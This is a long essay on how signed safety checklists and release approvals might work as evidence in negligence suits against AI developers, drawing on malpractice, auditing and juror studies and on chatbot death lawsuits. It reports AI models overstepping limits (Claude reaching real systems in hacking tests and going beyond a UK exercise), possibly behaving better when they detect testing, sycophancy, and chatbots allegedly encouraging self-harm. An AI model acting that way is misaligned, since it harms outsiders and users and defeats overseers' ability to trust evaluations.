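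These figures probably understate how much guidelines protect doctors. The lawyers also reported that a guideline that seemed to clear the doctor put them off suing, and insurers' files don't include claims that were never brought. A thorough checklist might protect an AI developer in the same way, but only if the claimant's lawyer sees it before deciding whether to sue, and companies' internal checklists, unlike guidelines, usually aren't public.

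Claims files omit many other disputes. *An “Epidemic” of Medical Malpractice?*, a commentary from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, challenges much of what people concluded from a well-known Harvard study of hospital injuries. But it lists among the study's main findings that relatively few injured patients sued.

*Will Practice Guidelines Provide Malpractice Defense?* (Holzer, 1994) describes a five-year programme in Maine that tried to make guidelines more useful to defendants. From 1 January 1992, doctors in anaesthesiology, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, and radiology could use 20 guidelines as a defence. The White House wanted a federal pilot based on the same idea. Doctors appear to have raised the defence very rarely, so the programme provides little evidence of how juries would have treated it.

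In *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014), Kachalia and colleagues estimated how a safe harbour, a law protecting doctors who followed guidelines, would have changed the outcomes of malpractice claims that closed in Oregon between 2002 and 2009. According to KevinMD (2014), a medical blog, only 3 of 970 claims would have turned in the doctor's favour, while 14 would probably have turned against the doctor. Becker's ASC Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor Better for Patient Safety Than Physician Liability* puts the share that would have turned in the doctor's favour at 1%, perhaps because it counts only some of the claims. A safe harbour helps only doctors who followed a guideline and would otherwise have lost, and very few of the Oregon claims involved such doctors.

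Patients stood to gain more. The researchers found that following the guidelines would have prevented the injury in 41 cases. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor* reports that the reviewers considered the harm avoidable in 63.1% of the claims in which doctors had not followed the guidelines.

The Oregon result may not apply well to a law like Illinois's failed SB 3444, because many more defendants can qualify for protection if they write their own protocol than if they must follow designated guidelines.

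Dutch researchers examined whether a checklist would have prevented 294 surgical malpractice claims arising from incidents in 2004 and 2005. The largest Dutch medical liability insurer had accepted or settled all of them. The researchers compared the causes of the claims with SURPASS, a checklist that follows a patient from admission to discharge. They judged that the checklist might have intercepted 29% of the 412 contributing factors, and that it might have prevented 40% of the deaths and 29% of the incidents that caused permanent damage.

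The reviewers knew what had gone wrong, which makes it easier to see how a checklist could have helped. They also had to assume that staff would actually do the checks, which the observers in Copenhagen and Australia gave good reason to doubt. Even on these assumptions, the checklist could not have addressed most of the contributing factors. Failure in diagnosis was one of the two most common types of incident, and errors of thinking or judgement contributed to two-thirds of the claims.

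### Doctors who accept or reject AI advice

Researchers can't isolate the effect of compliance using claims files, because doctors who follow guidelines may also be more careful in other ways. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving randomly assigned groups versions of a story that differ in only one detail.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Each read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with help from an AI system, which recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher score meant a lower risk of liability.

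Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
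|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, a doctor who rejected the AI's advice and gave the standard dose scored lower than one who followed the AI's advice and gave five times as much, so agreeing with the AI protected the doctor more than keeping to established practice. By 2023, the difference among Americans was too small to distinguish from chance.

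Tacconelli and colleagues go further and call these two decisions statistically equivalent. Their test allowed a difference of up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points for the American sample. But they treated a smaller gap of 0.71 points between accepting and rejecting standard advice as an important finding. A safer conclusion is that any difference is modest.

The German doctors were more lenient than the lay participants. If English courts applied *Bolam* to AI developers, and so gave great weight to other engineers' opinions, a developer might benefit from similar leniency. An American jury would probably be less lenient.

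Neither experiment was much like a trial. Participants heard no expert witnesses or cross-examination, and they rated the decision individually instead of reaching a verdict as a group. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 people who failed comprehension checks, though including them did not change the main result. A court can't remove jurors for misunderstanding the facts, but the other jurors may correct them.

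Ignoring a warning may also affect the size of the award. In a 2008 experiment about a doctor deciding whether to operate, using a diagnostic aid did not affect whether mock jurors found that the doctor had met the standard of care. But when they held a doctor liable, they punished one who had defied the aid more heavily than one who had followed it.

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how jurors treat radiologists who miss something that AI has found. More than 1,300 people considered two cases, one about a missed brain bleed and one about a missed chest abnormality. For the brain bleed, Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that just over 56% sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, half did when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters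 did when the AI had found it.

In the version where the radiologist and the AI both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as perfect until someone tells them otherwise. That would explain the penalty for contradicting a correct AI better than it explains this result, since here the radiologist and the AI agreed.

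For an AI developer, the nearest parallel is a manager who signs a release after an automated safety test has flagged a fault. Jurors might treat that manager more harshly than if the company had never run the test. The experimental findings offer some support for Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from investigating their products, although the participants were judging a doctor.

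People may be less likely to side with an injured patient if the radiologist followed a more careful procedure. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's group gave 282 people the brain bleed case in which the AI was right. Some read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Others read that he had examined it both before and after seeing the result. The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions, but 74.7% of the first group sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of the second.

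This is the best evidence so far that jurors reward a careful procedure even when it fails to prevent harm. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the researchers did not explore why. Participants may have valued the extra reading, or that the radiologist formed his own opinion first. They also accepted without proof that he had read the scan twice, but a developer would have to prove that its engineers had followed the procedure, and the claimant's lawyer could question them about it.

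### Working papers and company policies

Auditors are in some ways more like AI developers than doctors are. They test something complicated, keep a file of what they did, and may be sued if they miss a serious problem.

In *The Impact of Audit Evidence Documentation on Jurors' Negligence Verdicts*, Backof (2015) varied what the auditors' file contained. Jurors were more likely to find the auditors negligent when the file showed that they had considered alternative accounting treatments, because the error in the accounts then seemed more foreseeable. Jurors awarded lower damages if the file also linked each risk to the work the auditors had done to address it. A line on an AI checklist reading "self-harm risk considered" might therefore hurt the developer, especially if the checklist doesn't also record what the engineers did about the risk.

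Doing more work may also raise jurors' expectations. *Malleable Standards of Care Required by Jurors When Assessing Auditor Negligence* (Maksymov and Nelson, 2017) reports four experiments, one of which varied the size of the sample that auditors tested. Jurors based the standard of care they required partly on how much testing the auditors had done. A larger sample therefore made the audit look better but also raised the standard it had to meet, which offset some of the benefit. A developer that ran 1,000 test conversations might similarly have to explain why it didn't run 2,000.

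Jurors may give less weight to a company's policy than to the work done under it. Brazel, Gimbar and Schaefer (2021), in *The Case of Undetected Fraud*, told some participants that an audit firm required a specific level of scepticism in high-risk areas. This did not significantly reduce negligence findings against auditors who had missed a fraud. Explaining how an auditor's job differs from a fraud examiner's did reduce them, and there was some evidence that being more sceptical in practice also helped. A developer might therefore gain more from having an expert explain what pre-deployment tests can detect than from showing the jury its testing policy.

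Some safety documents may anger jurors. *Corporate risk analysis* warns that even a sound analysis of risks and costs can lead a jury to award punitive damages, because balancing lives against money offends people. A company that worked through the Hand formula on paper before an accident did roughly what the law recommends, but the claimant's lawyer could read the calculation aloud to the jury.

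Claimants' lawyers can also attack tests that a company ran on its own product. The Jury Expert's *A Large-Scale Online Mock Trial Experiment Sheds Light on the Practical Needs* describes a mock trial about a baseball injury in which 55% of jurors sided with the plaintiffs. It lists "self-serving product testing" among the recurring themes in claims against manufacturers. An outside auditor's report might be harder to attack this way, although the company would still have paid for it.

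### Companies as defendants

Results about doctors may overstate how much compliance would help an AI company, which may have no settled professional standard to rely on. Jurors may also be less sympathetic to companies. MacCoun's *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries* reports two experiments with citizens on jury duty, in which the defendant was described as a poor person, a wealthy person or a corporation with the same assets as the wealthy person. In the first experiment, jurors were more likely to find the corporation liable than the wealthy person, so wealth alone could not explain the difference.

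In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 participants each divided the fault for two incidents among the victim, the company that deployed the generative AI, the person using it and the AI system itself. In one incident, an AI system deleted a business's files. Although the law does not treat an AI system as a person who can be at fault, 36% of participants blamed it in at least one incident.

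The researchers then explained this rule and asked participants to divide the fault again. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Some of this came from participants scaling up everyone's share to fill the gap, but the figure was still 27% after the researchers allowed for that. One participant raised the victim's share from 10% to 25%. If the injury was worth $100,000 and the court reduced damages in proportion to the victim's fault, the victim would recover $75,000 instead of $90,000.

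The experiment varied the rules for dividing damages and did not test safety paperwork, but some participants' explanations suggest how jurors think about precautions. In a case about deleted files, one participant put half the blame on the victim, who had ignored two emails recommending backups. A developer with a record of its warnings might benefit from such reasoning. Another participant at first put no blame on the company for a harmful diet plan, then assigned it 10% after thinking that it could have trained the AI to ask about existing illnesses in several ways. A developer that completes its checklist could therefore still be blamed if a juror thinks of a precaution the list left out.

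No published experiment appears to have tested how jurors treat a signed AI safety checklist. A useful experiment would give mock jurors the same chatbot injury case with a completed checklist, a checklist with one blank line, or no checklist. It would also need a version in which computer logs contradict one of the ticks, and a lawyer to cross-examine the person who signed. Ideally, participants would deliberate in groups, because a single juror who notices the blank line may alert the others.

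## What AI developers sign before release

AI developers publish a good deal about how they decide whether to release a model, but not much about who signs which documents. The clearest official design for a signed AI safety checklist is in a US policy on self-driving cars that the government replaced after a year.

### The 2016 safety assessment letter

In its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, planned to ask companies for a safety assessment letter on each automated driving system. The letter would cover 15 areas, including cybersecurity, crashworthiness, the conditions in which the car could drive itself and what it would do if the system failed. For each area, the company would tick that it met the guidance, that it did not, or that the area did not apply. An authorised company official would sign and date each of the 15 answers, giving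 their name and title. NHTSA wanted the signatures to ensure awareness and oversight inside the company.

Companies were to send the letter at least four months before testing a new automated feature on public roads, and another after any significant update, such as new software that let the car drive faster or on other kinds of road. A claimant could therefore have used the letters to show a court which official had vouched for each version, and when.

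The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) described the signed letter as certifying that vehicles "are ready for public roads". Signing the form meant less than that, because an official could truthfully sign it while stating that the company did not meet the guidance. Even 15 ticks for "meets" would have meant only that the company thought it had followed some fairly general advice. On system safety, for example, the advice was to follow "a robust design and validation process", and two competent engineers might disagree about whether a company had done so. The letter was also voluntary, and NHTSA had to complete a federal paperwork review before it could start requesting it.

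In September 2017 NHTSA replaced the letter with a voluntary safety self-assessment and reduced the number of areas covered to 12. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* suggests the kind of summary a company might give the public. *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, from the free-market think tank CEI, welcomed the removal of privacy, registration and certification, and ethical considerations, the last on the grounds that nobody agreed on the right ethical framework. According to NHTSA's *US DOT Releases New Automated Driving Systems Guidance*, companies did not need to wait before testing or deploying their systems. NHTSA set no rules on format or publication, and it now described sending the agency a copy as a courtesy.

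A company could therefore comply by publishing a brochure that nobody had signed. By 2025, NHTSA seems to have expected few companies to do even that. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2025) reduced the estimated number of responses from 20 to four, at about 600 hours of work each. A public self-assessment can still help a claimant who shows that it was false, but without a signature she would have to find out which employee to question about it.

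### Who approves a frontier model

By March 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their most capable models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety claims. Ten of the policies included some form of accountability, such as oversight by a board or outside body, but only eight set conditions for halting a deployment. California and other states have since required such documents from large developers.

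Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts draft a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of its models and its precautions against them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide whether its risk assessment is good enough for any deployment plans. The report then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. They have to approve it themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The approval procedure does not mention a signature.

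Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than for each release, with a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between. Each new model also gets a system card, a public document describing how the company tested it. A claimant might find that the Risk Report the chief executive approved does not cover the model that injured her, and that no named person approved that model's system card.

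Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on the precautions. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. A committee of the board can reverse the decision. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework require a safety case once a model reaches a listed level of dangerous capability. One of the company's governance bodies must find the safety case adequate before general release.

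None of these published procedures appears to require anyone to sign a list of completed steps. The companies may well keep signed forms internally, and an approval can be useful evidence without a signature. If the officer clicked "approve" in a company system under her own login, the record would show who approved the release and when almost as well as a signature would. A claimant's lawyer should therefore ask for approval logs, committee minutes and messages, as well as anything called a checklist.

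An approval procedure also looks more convincing if it sometimes stops a release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A developer that had paused releases could more easily persuade a jury that its executives did not automatically approve whatever engineers proposed, although the jury might ask why earlier releases had gone ahead.

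### Signatures that governments require

Article 47 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to draw up a signed declaration of conformity. The declaration includes the place and date, the signer's name and function, and on whose behalf they sign. In it, the provider declares that the system meets the act's requirements and takes responsibility for its compliance. The provider must keep the declaration up to date and available to regulators for ten years. The act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

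The declaration is a single statement about the finished system, and separate technical documentation contains the details of the testing. For most high-risk systems outside regulated products, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't high-risk under the act, so it doesn't need a declaration.

US federal agencies must follow a different rule when they use AI themselves. The Office of Management and Budget's Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, which is roughly AI whose output largely determines decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Before using it, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, likely effects and costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and the official who accepts the risk signs. An agency's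 chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing, but the agency must publish a summary.

By signing, the official acknowledges that some risk remains and takes responsibility for going ahead anyway. For most AI systems, this is probably more honest than ticking a box marked "safe". A private developer might still hesitate to copy the form, because a claimant would use it to prove that the company knew of the risk.

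| Document | Who signs or approves | What it covers | Evidence behind it | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle letter, 2016 plan | Company official signs for each area | 15 safety areas | Short summary; NHTSA could ask for more | Sent to NHTSA |
| US vehicle self-assessment, 2017 | No signer specified | 12 safety areas | Company's choice | Encouraged |
| Anthropic Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve | Catastrophic risks from its models | Test results, precautions and reasoning | Yes, with redactions |
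| OpenAI Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Chief executive or delegate decides | Listed severe risks | Test results and review of safeguards | In summary, through system cards |
| Google DeepMind safety case | Governance body approves | Dangerous capability levels the model has reached | Argument that the risk is acceptable | In summary |
| EU declaration of conformity | Named person signs for the provider | The AI Act's requirements | Separate technical documentation | Copy in a public database for many systems |
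| US agency impact assessment | Official accepting the risk signs | Purpose, data, effects and costs | Testing and internal review | Not in full |

### What a signature adds

Because a signed checklist identifies who signed it, both sides know whom to call as a witness. If that person declines to attend, as the highway inspector did in Karpasitis's case, the court can draw its own conclusions.

The date on a signed checklist establishes what the company knew and when. It can show that an engineer finished a test before the release, or that a manager approved the release before the results arrived. The signature is also evidence that a particular person knew of a listed danger, although she may have read only a summary.

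Signing may also expose a person to punishment for a false statement. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency, so an official who lied in a letter to NHTSA would have risked prosecution. The crime does not depend on a signature, but a signature makes it easier to prove who made the statement. Someone who signs a checklist that stays inside a company faces much less personal risk. She could lose her job, and might be liable if her own carelessness caused an injury, but claimants usually sue the employer, which is generally liable for its employees' negligence and has more money.

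The risk of personal liability could make signers more careful. It could also lead them to qualify every statement with "to the best of my knowledge" or to pass the form to a junior colleague.

Signers can vouch only for what they are in a position to know. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, for example, was 186 pages long. A chief executive can truthfully confirm having read it and decided to accept the risk, but cannot personally confirm that each test ran properly. The engineers who ran the tests are better placed to do that.

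The signer also has to be clear about which question she is answering. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents about a threshold in the company's safety policy, which is met if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. The system card of 9 November for a model called Claude Mythos 5.2 concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But a manager who had ticked "threshold not met" on 9 November would struggle to explain this to a jury, unless the form said that the answer concerned only that model.

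### Simulations connected to the internet

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude, its family of AI models, had gained access to real organisations' computer systems during tests of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Each time, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in these tests.

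Suppose the checklist for such a test had included the line "environment isolated from the internet". An engineer who relied on the partner's description could have signed it in good faith, even though it was false. Her signature would have added no evidence beyond that description. If the line had instead required her to try to reach an outside website from inside the environment and attach the result, she would probably have found the fault.

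The search for incidents had a similar problem. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed some transcripts that belonged in that group, and in August staff assembling material for METR found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further case as serious. If a manager had signed a statement in July that the company had checked every relevant test, the statement would have been false, even though the manager believed it.

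Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a separate one in British government testing, to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A claimant whose computers Claude had entered would find the security failure easier to prove than the models' faults. Checking a connection takes little effort, so omitting the check would be hard to justify under the Hand formula. A checklist signed before release would have come too late for her, because the harm happened during testing. A developer whose tests can hurt outsiders also needs a checklist before the tests.

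### What outside reviewers found

METR examined the reasoning behind one of Anthropic's approvals. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the company's conclusion that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

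Both sides in a lawsuit could use this review. Anthropic could point out that independent experts agreed with its conclusion. A claimant could reply that the experts agreed for reasons that had little to do with how careful the company was, and that Anthropic had a written warning from October onward that its methods might miss a problem. The warning would be particularly useful to a claimant injured by a model released after that date. An executive's approval of the report could not settle the argument, because the evidence could be inadequate even if the conclusion was correct.

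Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had more access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it again agreed that the risk had been low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the corresponding section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

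The public cannot fully check METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. A court could order a company to produce such evidence and keep it confidential, so an expert witness in a lawsuit might see more than the readers of a voluntary review.

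Anthropic's chief executive has since gone further, calling for legislation that requires risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators with access similar to that of employees (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some embedded evaluators. An evaluator who watched the tests could vouch for much more than one who only read the finished report.

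### Changes after release

A signed checklist describes a system on one date, and AI models and their safeguards change often. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the August Risk Report covered Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July. The report therefore did not cover Claude Opus 5, which came out later. By November the company had released Mythos 5.2 and changed the rules its executives were applying. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of the scaling policy between February and May, and a fifth took effect in July. A form confirming "compliance with the scaling policy" would mean little without a version number.

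Safeguards can also fail without anyone changing the model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests. The gap led Anthropic to revise its past assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. A release checklist recording that the filters were in place would have looked complete throughout those eleven months. As in the supermarket cases, a court would probably ask about the last check before the accident, so a developer also needs records of checks after release.

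The 2016 vehicle policy required a new letter after each significant update. That rule is harder to apply to a chatbot. NHTSA could list changes that obviously mattered, such as a higher top speed, but a small change to a language model's training can affect its answers on subjects the engineers were not thinking about. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that its standard tests and small trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. None of the tests it used to approve releases specifically checked for flattery, so OpenAI could have truthfully ticked every box on a checklist of those tests.

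### Why a passed test proves less than a swept floor

A safety test on an AI model is weaker evidence of safety than an inspection of a supermarket floor. Testers are less sure what a safe model looks like than a supervisor is about a clean floor. They also have less reason to conclude that a hazard they didn't see is absent, or that the next user will encounter the same conditions they tested.

An item such as "tested for self-harm risk" leaves the amount of testing open. It could mean ten questions in English or thousands of hours-long conversations in many languages. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and it relies instead on "a strong argument" for safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives an example of such an argument. Its headings include the claims that a kind of hidden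 fault is "very unlikely" and that particular training processes are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced it. An executive can agree with these judgements, but cannot confirm them as a cleaner can confirm having mopped an aisle.

The result also depends on how thoroughly the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer, or asking it to reason step by step. A dangerous model can look harmless when tested without these techniques. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low and started tracking the gaps, but a form that recorded only "capability test passed" would not have shown them. In METR's 2025 comparison, only seven of the twelve companies' policies dealt with the problem of tests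 underestimating a model's abilities.

The British incident shows how easily a short test could miss a fault. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately allowed it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. If each run independently had that chance of going wrong, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing no problem, and one who stopped after ten would have had about a 10% chance. A tick for "no unauthorised actions observed" is therefore of little use unless the checklist also records the number of runs.

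Ruling out rare failures requires far more testing. Suppose an AI developer runs 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and the model handles all of them well. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the developer would still get a clean result about one time in 20, so the test cannot comfortably exclude a rate that high. At that rate, a million real conversations would include 3,000 failures. This calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, but real users may be more distressed, talk for longer or phrase things in ways no tester thought of.

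A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. The August Risk Report lists among its limitations that this may be more common than Anthropic believes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute agreed that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise, but disagreed about whether better training or awareness of being tested explained it. An improvement due to training should carry over to customers' use, but if the models had merely detected the test, a signed record of good results would be little evidence of how they behave after release, even if the engineer recorded every run accurately.

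## AI lawsuits so far and a worked case

By December 2026 many people had sued AI developers over deaths and injuries, often alleging that the developer had tested its model badly or too quickly. Families have made detailed allegations, judges have ruled on preliminary points, one well-known case has settled, and the best-known verdict was in a case about a car. No court appears to have published a ruling that weighs a developer's pre-release testing records.

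### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. The defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbots' words and that Character.AI was a service rather than a product.

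On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims, including negligence. She declined to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech at that stage, and she allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide what testing the company had done or whether it was enough.

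In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, without publishing the terms. The settlement sets no precedent. It also reveals little about the company's safety records, because a company with good records may still settle to avoid publicity and legal costs.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the week of testing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model to one week. Altman had allegedly moved the launch to 13 May 2024, a day before Google was due to present a new model, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for ways GPT-4o could cause harm.

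The family took the one-week figure from press reports. An employee had said that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe, adding, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, conceded that the testing had been "squeezed". But according to the Sun Journal, an OpenAI representative also said that the team had the full support of top executives, who had agreed to launch an earlier, tested version if the results were alarming.

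Other claimants have repeated the allegation. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains the same quotation from the employee, and Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* lists flawed testing of GPT-4o among the state's allegations. This repetition adds little support because the complaints seem to rely largely on the same reports. OpenAI's computer logs should show which tests ran that week and which planned tests staff dropped.

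Proving that testing took a week would not prove breach, because a week could be enough if engineers had prepared the tests beforehand and computers ran them in parallel. The family would do better to identify a test that OpenAI left out and show that the test would have revealed the fault.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, suggests that the company originally tested GPT-4o with single questions. The model scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested it in conversations with several turns, it scored 73.5%. A release checklist entry reading "self-harm instructions: 100%" would have been true, but it would not have shown how the model performed in long conversations like Adam's. The later test may also have used harder questions, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference.

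On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The family calls this an admission that OpenAI knew about the fault. OpenAI says in the post only that it had learned this "over time", and a court would need to know whether that was before Adam's death. In *Behind the Curtain*, the Axios journalists VandeHei and Allen (2026) predict that lawyers will push companies to be less candid, because honest warnings are useful evidence that a danger was foreseeable. They also mention the counterargument that a company which spoke about dangers often and tried to reduce them was being careful.

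The family also alleges that five days before the launch, OpenAI dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and instructed it instead to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and stay in the conversation. The dated versions of OpenAI's rules for the model would make the change easy to prove. Proving that the change was careless would be harder, because OpenAI could argue that a flat refusal might leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to.

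A checklist from May 2024 would also have been eleven months old when Adam died. Some of the most damaging evidence may come from records made after release. The family alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If so, the system had recorded the danger many times, and the family could argue that OpenAI should have acted on it no matter how well it had tested the model.

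OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It told the court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company wrote that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively and that OpenAI had given the court the transcripts under seal. That public statement does not answer the allegation about testing.

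### First County Bank v. OpenAI

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, at their home in Connecticut. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in December. The bank alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg's belief that his mother was spying on him (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*). Adams had never used ChatGPT.

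The bank repeats the allegation about the week of testing. It also alleges that a Deployment Safety Board run jointly by OpenAI and Microsoft approved GPT-4o even though the board knew the companies had cut the testing short. Any minutes the board kept could show who approved the release and what those members had read. The minutes might help the companies if they show that members asked good questions and received satisfactory answers. The bank is seeking punitive damages, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025), and minutes showing that members knew important tests were missing could support that claim.

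OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and described improvements to ChatGPT, but did not address the merits of the claim. Microsoft did not immediately respond to reporters. The companies may argue that Soelberg's illness and his own decision caused the death. The bank would then have to prove that better testing would have produced a model that responded differently to him.

Soelberg's own estate has also sued, alleging defective design, failure to warn and negligence, according to its lawyers, Hagens Berman. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause what appears to be that case because the state cases would not resolve every claim (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

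### Rulings in 2026

On 3 February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve claims against OpenAI, including *Raine* and *First County Bank*, whose claimants had objected. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) also paused all twelve until another judge took over, and barred motions about disclosure in the meantime. The claimants who had asked for coordination expected to deal with terabytes of electronic data. Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* reports 19 coordinated suits. No court appears to have ruled since then on the quality of the testing in *Raine* or *First County Bank*, so the claims about it remain allegations.

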